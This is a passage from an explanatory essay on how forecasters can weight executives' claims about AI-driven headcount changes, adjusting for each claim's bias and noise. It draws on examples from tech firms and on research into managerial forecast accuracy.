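| New estimate | −5 + 0.2 × (−20) = −9% | −5 + 0.8 × (−5) = −9% |
| Standard deviation of the new estimate | 8.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Chance of a cut deeper than 20% | 11% | less than 1% |

Both claims lead to the same estimate, although one is four times as large as the other. The outsider can be more certain of that estimate after the filed plan than after the interview. Before either claim, the chance of a cut deeper than 20% was about 7%. The interview raises it to 11%, while the filed plan almost rules it out.

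An outsider who hears both claims should estimate about −9.8%. If the outsider already knows the filed plan, the dramatic interview changes the estimate by less than a percentage point.

The outsider's estimate in the interview case depends heavily on the assumed bias. It would have been −12% assuming no bias and −6% assuming a bias of −30 points.

The formula works the same way for executives who play automation down. Suppose an executive tells staff that their department won't shrink, and such assurances have been 5 points too optimistic on average, with noise of 10 points. Correcting for the bias turns the claimed 0% change into −5%, which the outsider already expected. The estimate stays at −5%, but its standard deviation falls from 10 points to about 7, as it would after any claim with that much noise.

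The weight w equals the slope in Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression if an outsider's only prior is the average for all firms. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, the slope for executives' hiring forecasts was 0.47, which gives a measured weight of about 0.47 for a private forecast of total headcount one year ahead. Someone who also knows the firm's hiring history should use a lower weight, because the executive's forecast adds less information. If that history halves the standard deviation of the prior, w falls to about 0.18.

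Executives' confidence is a poor guide to how far results may differ from their forecasts. Using a survey of US managers, Barrero (2022) found in *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs* that their sales forecasts were not too high on average, but that they underestimated how much sales would vary. They were also too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. If the same holds for hiring, expansion plans that follow a record quarter, as many at AI companies do, should be adjusted downward.

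Outsiders can also give information too much weight. Chen and Jiang found in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information* that stock analysts did this with their private information, especially when their forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus. A forecaster who has just heard a vivid remark from an executive could make the same mistake. Forecasters can guard against it by deciding how much bias and noise to assume for each kind of claim before they hear any.

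### Estimating bias and noise from a few cases

In principle, the bias and the noise are easy to calculate. The bias is the average of each claim minus the outcome that followed it, and the noise is the standard deviation of those differences.

The capital spending announcements show how fragile the result is. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent 22%, 22%, 16% and 10% more than they first announced. The average is 17.5% and the standard deviation is 5.7 points, which would make such announcements easy to correct. Adding Meta's 2023 plan, which was 23% too high, cuts the average to 9.4% and raises the standard deviation to 18.8 points. If the prior had a standard deviation of 20 points, that one case would lower w from 0.92 to 0.53.

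The noise estimate is very uncertain even without an odd case. If four past claims give an estimate of 20 points, as in the interview example, the 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 11 to 75 points, so w could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.44. With 25 claims, w could still be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.29. The forecaster can also allow for uncertainty about the bias by adding it to the noise, which lowers w from 0.20 to 0.17 with four claims.

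Besides Salesforce's engineering hiring freeze, few staffing claims by companies that sell AI have included both a number and a date that has passed, so even four pairs of claims and outcomes would be hard to find.

The best remedy is to use evidence from larger groups. A forecaster could start with the weight that fits hundreds of firms' hiring forecasts, adjust it only slightly for a particular executive, and adjust it more as that executive's cases build up. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions* proposed a program that would collect every checkable prediction by about 100 prominent people in AI and score them automatically. That would also reduce the bias towards famous claims, if the program gathered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

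### What should change the weight

An executive's forecast about the economy should carry almost no weight in predicting their own firm's staffing. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace almost half of US white-collar workers. According to 腾讯科技, Ford has since taken on hundreds of extra engineers. Farley may still be right about the country, but a forecast of Ford's engineering staff based on his prediction would have got the direction wrong.

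A claim deserves more weight if it names a job function and the prior covers the same one. Benioff's claim about Salesforce's engineers was informative about engineering headcount but nearly useless for predicting the company's total headcount. Predicting headcount from claims about shares of code or "work" takes several conversions, and each one adds noise.

A claim with a near date also deserves more weight, partly because people will still remember it when the date arrives. *Managers’ Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* points out that anyone checking a three-to-five-year growth forecast has to wait, remember who made it and calculate the result, so such forecasts may be little better than cheap talk. It also cites evidence that managers of struggling firms were less likely to leave if their forecasts had been more accurate, which suggests that managers have a career reason to be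 careful about claims that others will check. A forecaster still has to decide whether to lengthen the timeline an executive gives. Todd's factor of one to three comes mostly from claims about technology, and nobody has shown that it fits hiring plans.

The risk of a lawsuit discourages companies from inflating figures in legal filings, so it is reasonable to assume that an exact number there has little bias or noise. But most filings give no exact staffing numbers, and a sentence about "efficiencies" should barely change the estimate.

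A company's spending is good evidence only about what it pays for. Microsoft's $900 million for voluntary retirement is direct evidence of a smaller staff. A data-centre contract fifty times as large may be excellent evidence of expected sales, but it deserves little weight in a headcount forecast.

If an executive makes a claim against the company's interest, the forecaster can drop the correction for exaggeration and assume less noise. One example is Siemiatkowski's admission that Klarna's automated service was of lower quality, since he had been promoting it. But it can be hard to tell what is in a company's interest. Altman's admission about entry-level jobs looks unhelpful to a seller of automation, but it wasn't against OpenAI's interest if investors preferred the calmer message. Reuters reported that OpenAI was then preparing to file for a share sale that could raise at least $60 billion.

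A coming share sale is a reason to assume more bias and noise, at least in claims that investors like to hear. Li found that companies talked more about AI around share offerings without adding AI staff, which supports this, though those companies were outside the technology industry. In the interview example, raising the bias from −15 to −25 points and the noise from 20 to 30 would cut w to 0.1 and change the estimate from −9% to −6%.

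Repeating a claim shouldn't raise its weight. An executive who makes the same claim in an interview, a staff memo, a podcast and an earnings call has provided only one measurement, because each statement carries the same error. A forecaster who treated the four as independent would halve the noise to 10 points, raise w from 0.2 to 0.5, and move the estimate from −9% to −15% without learning anything new.
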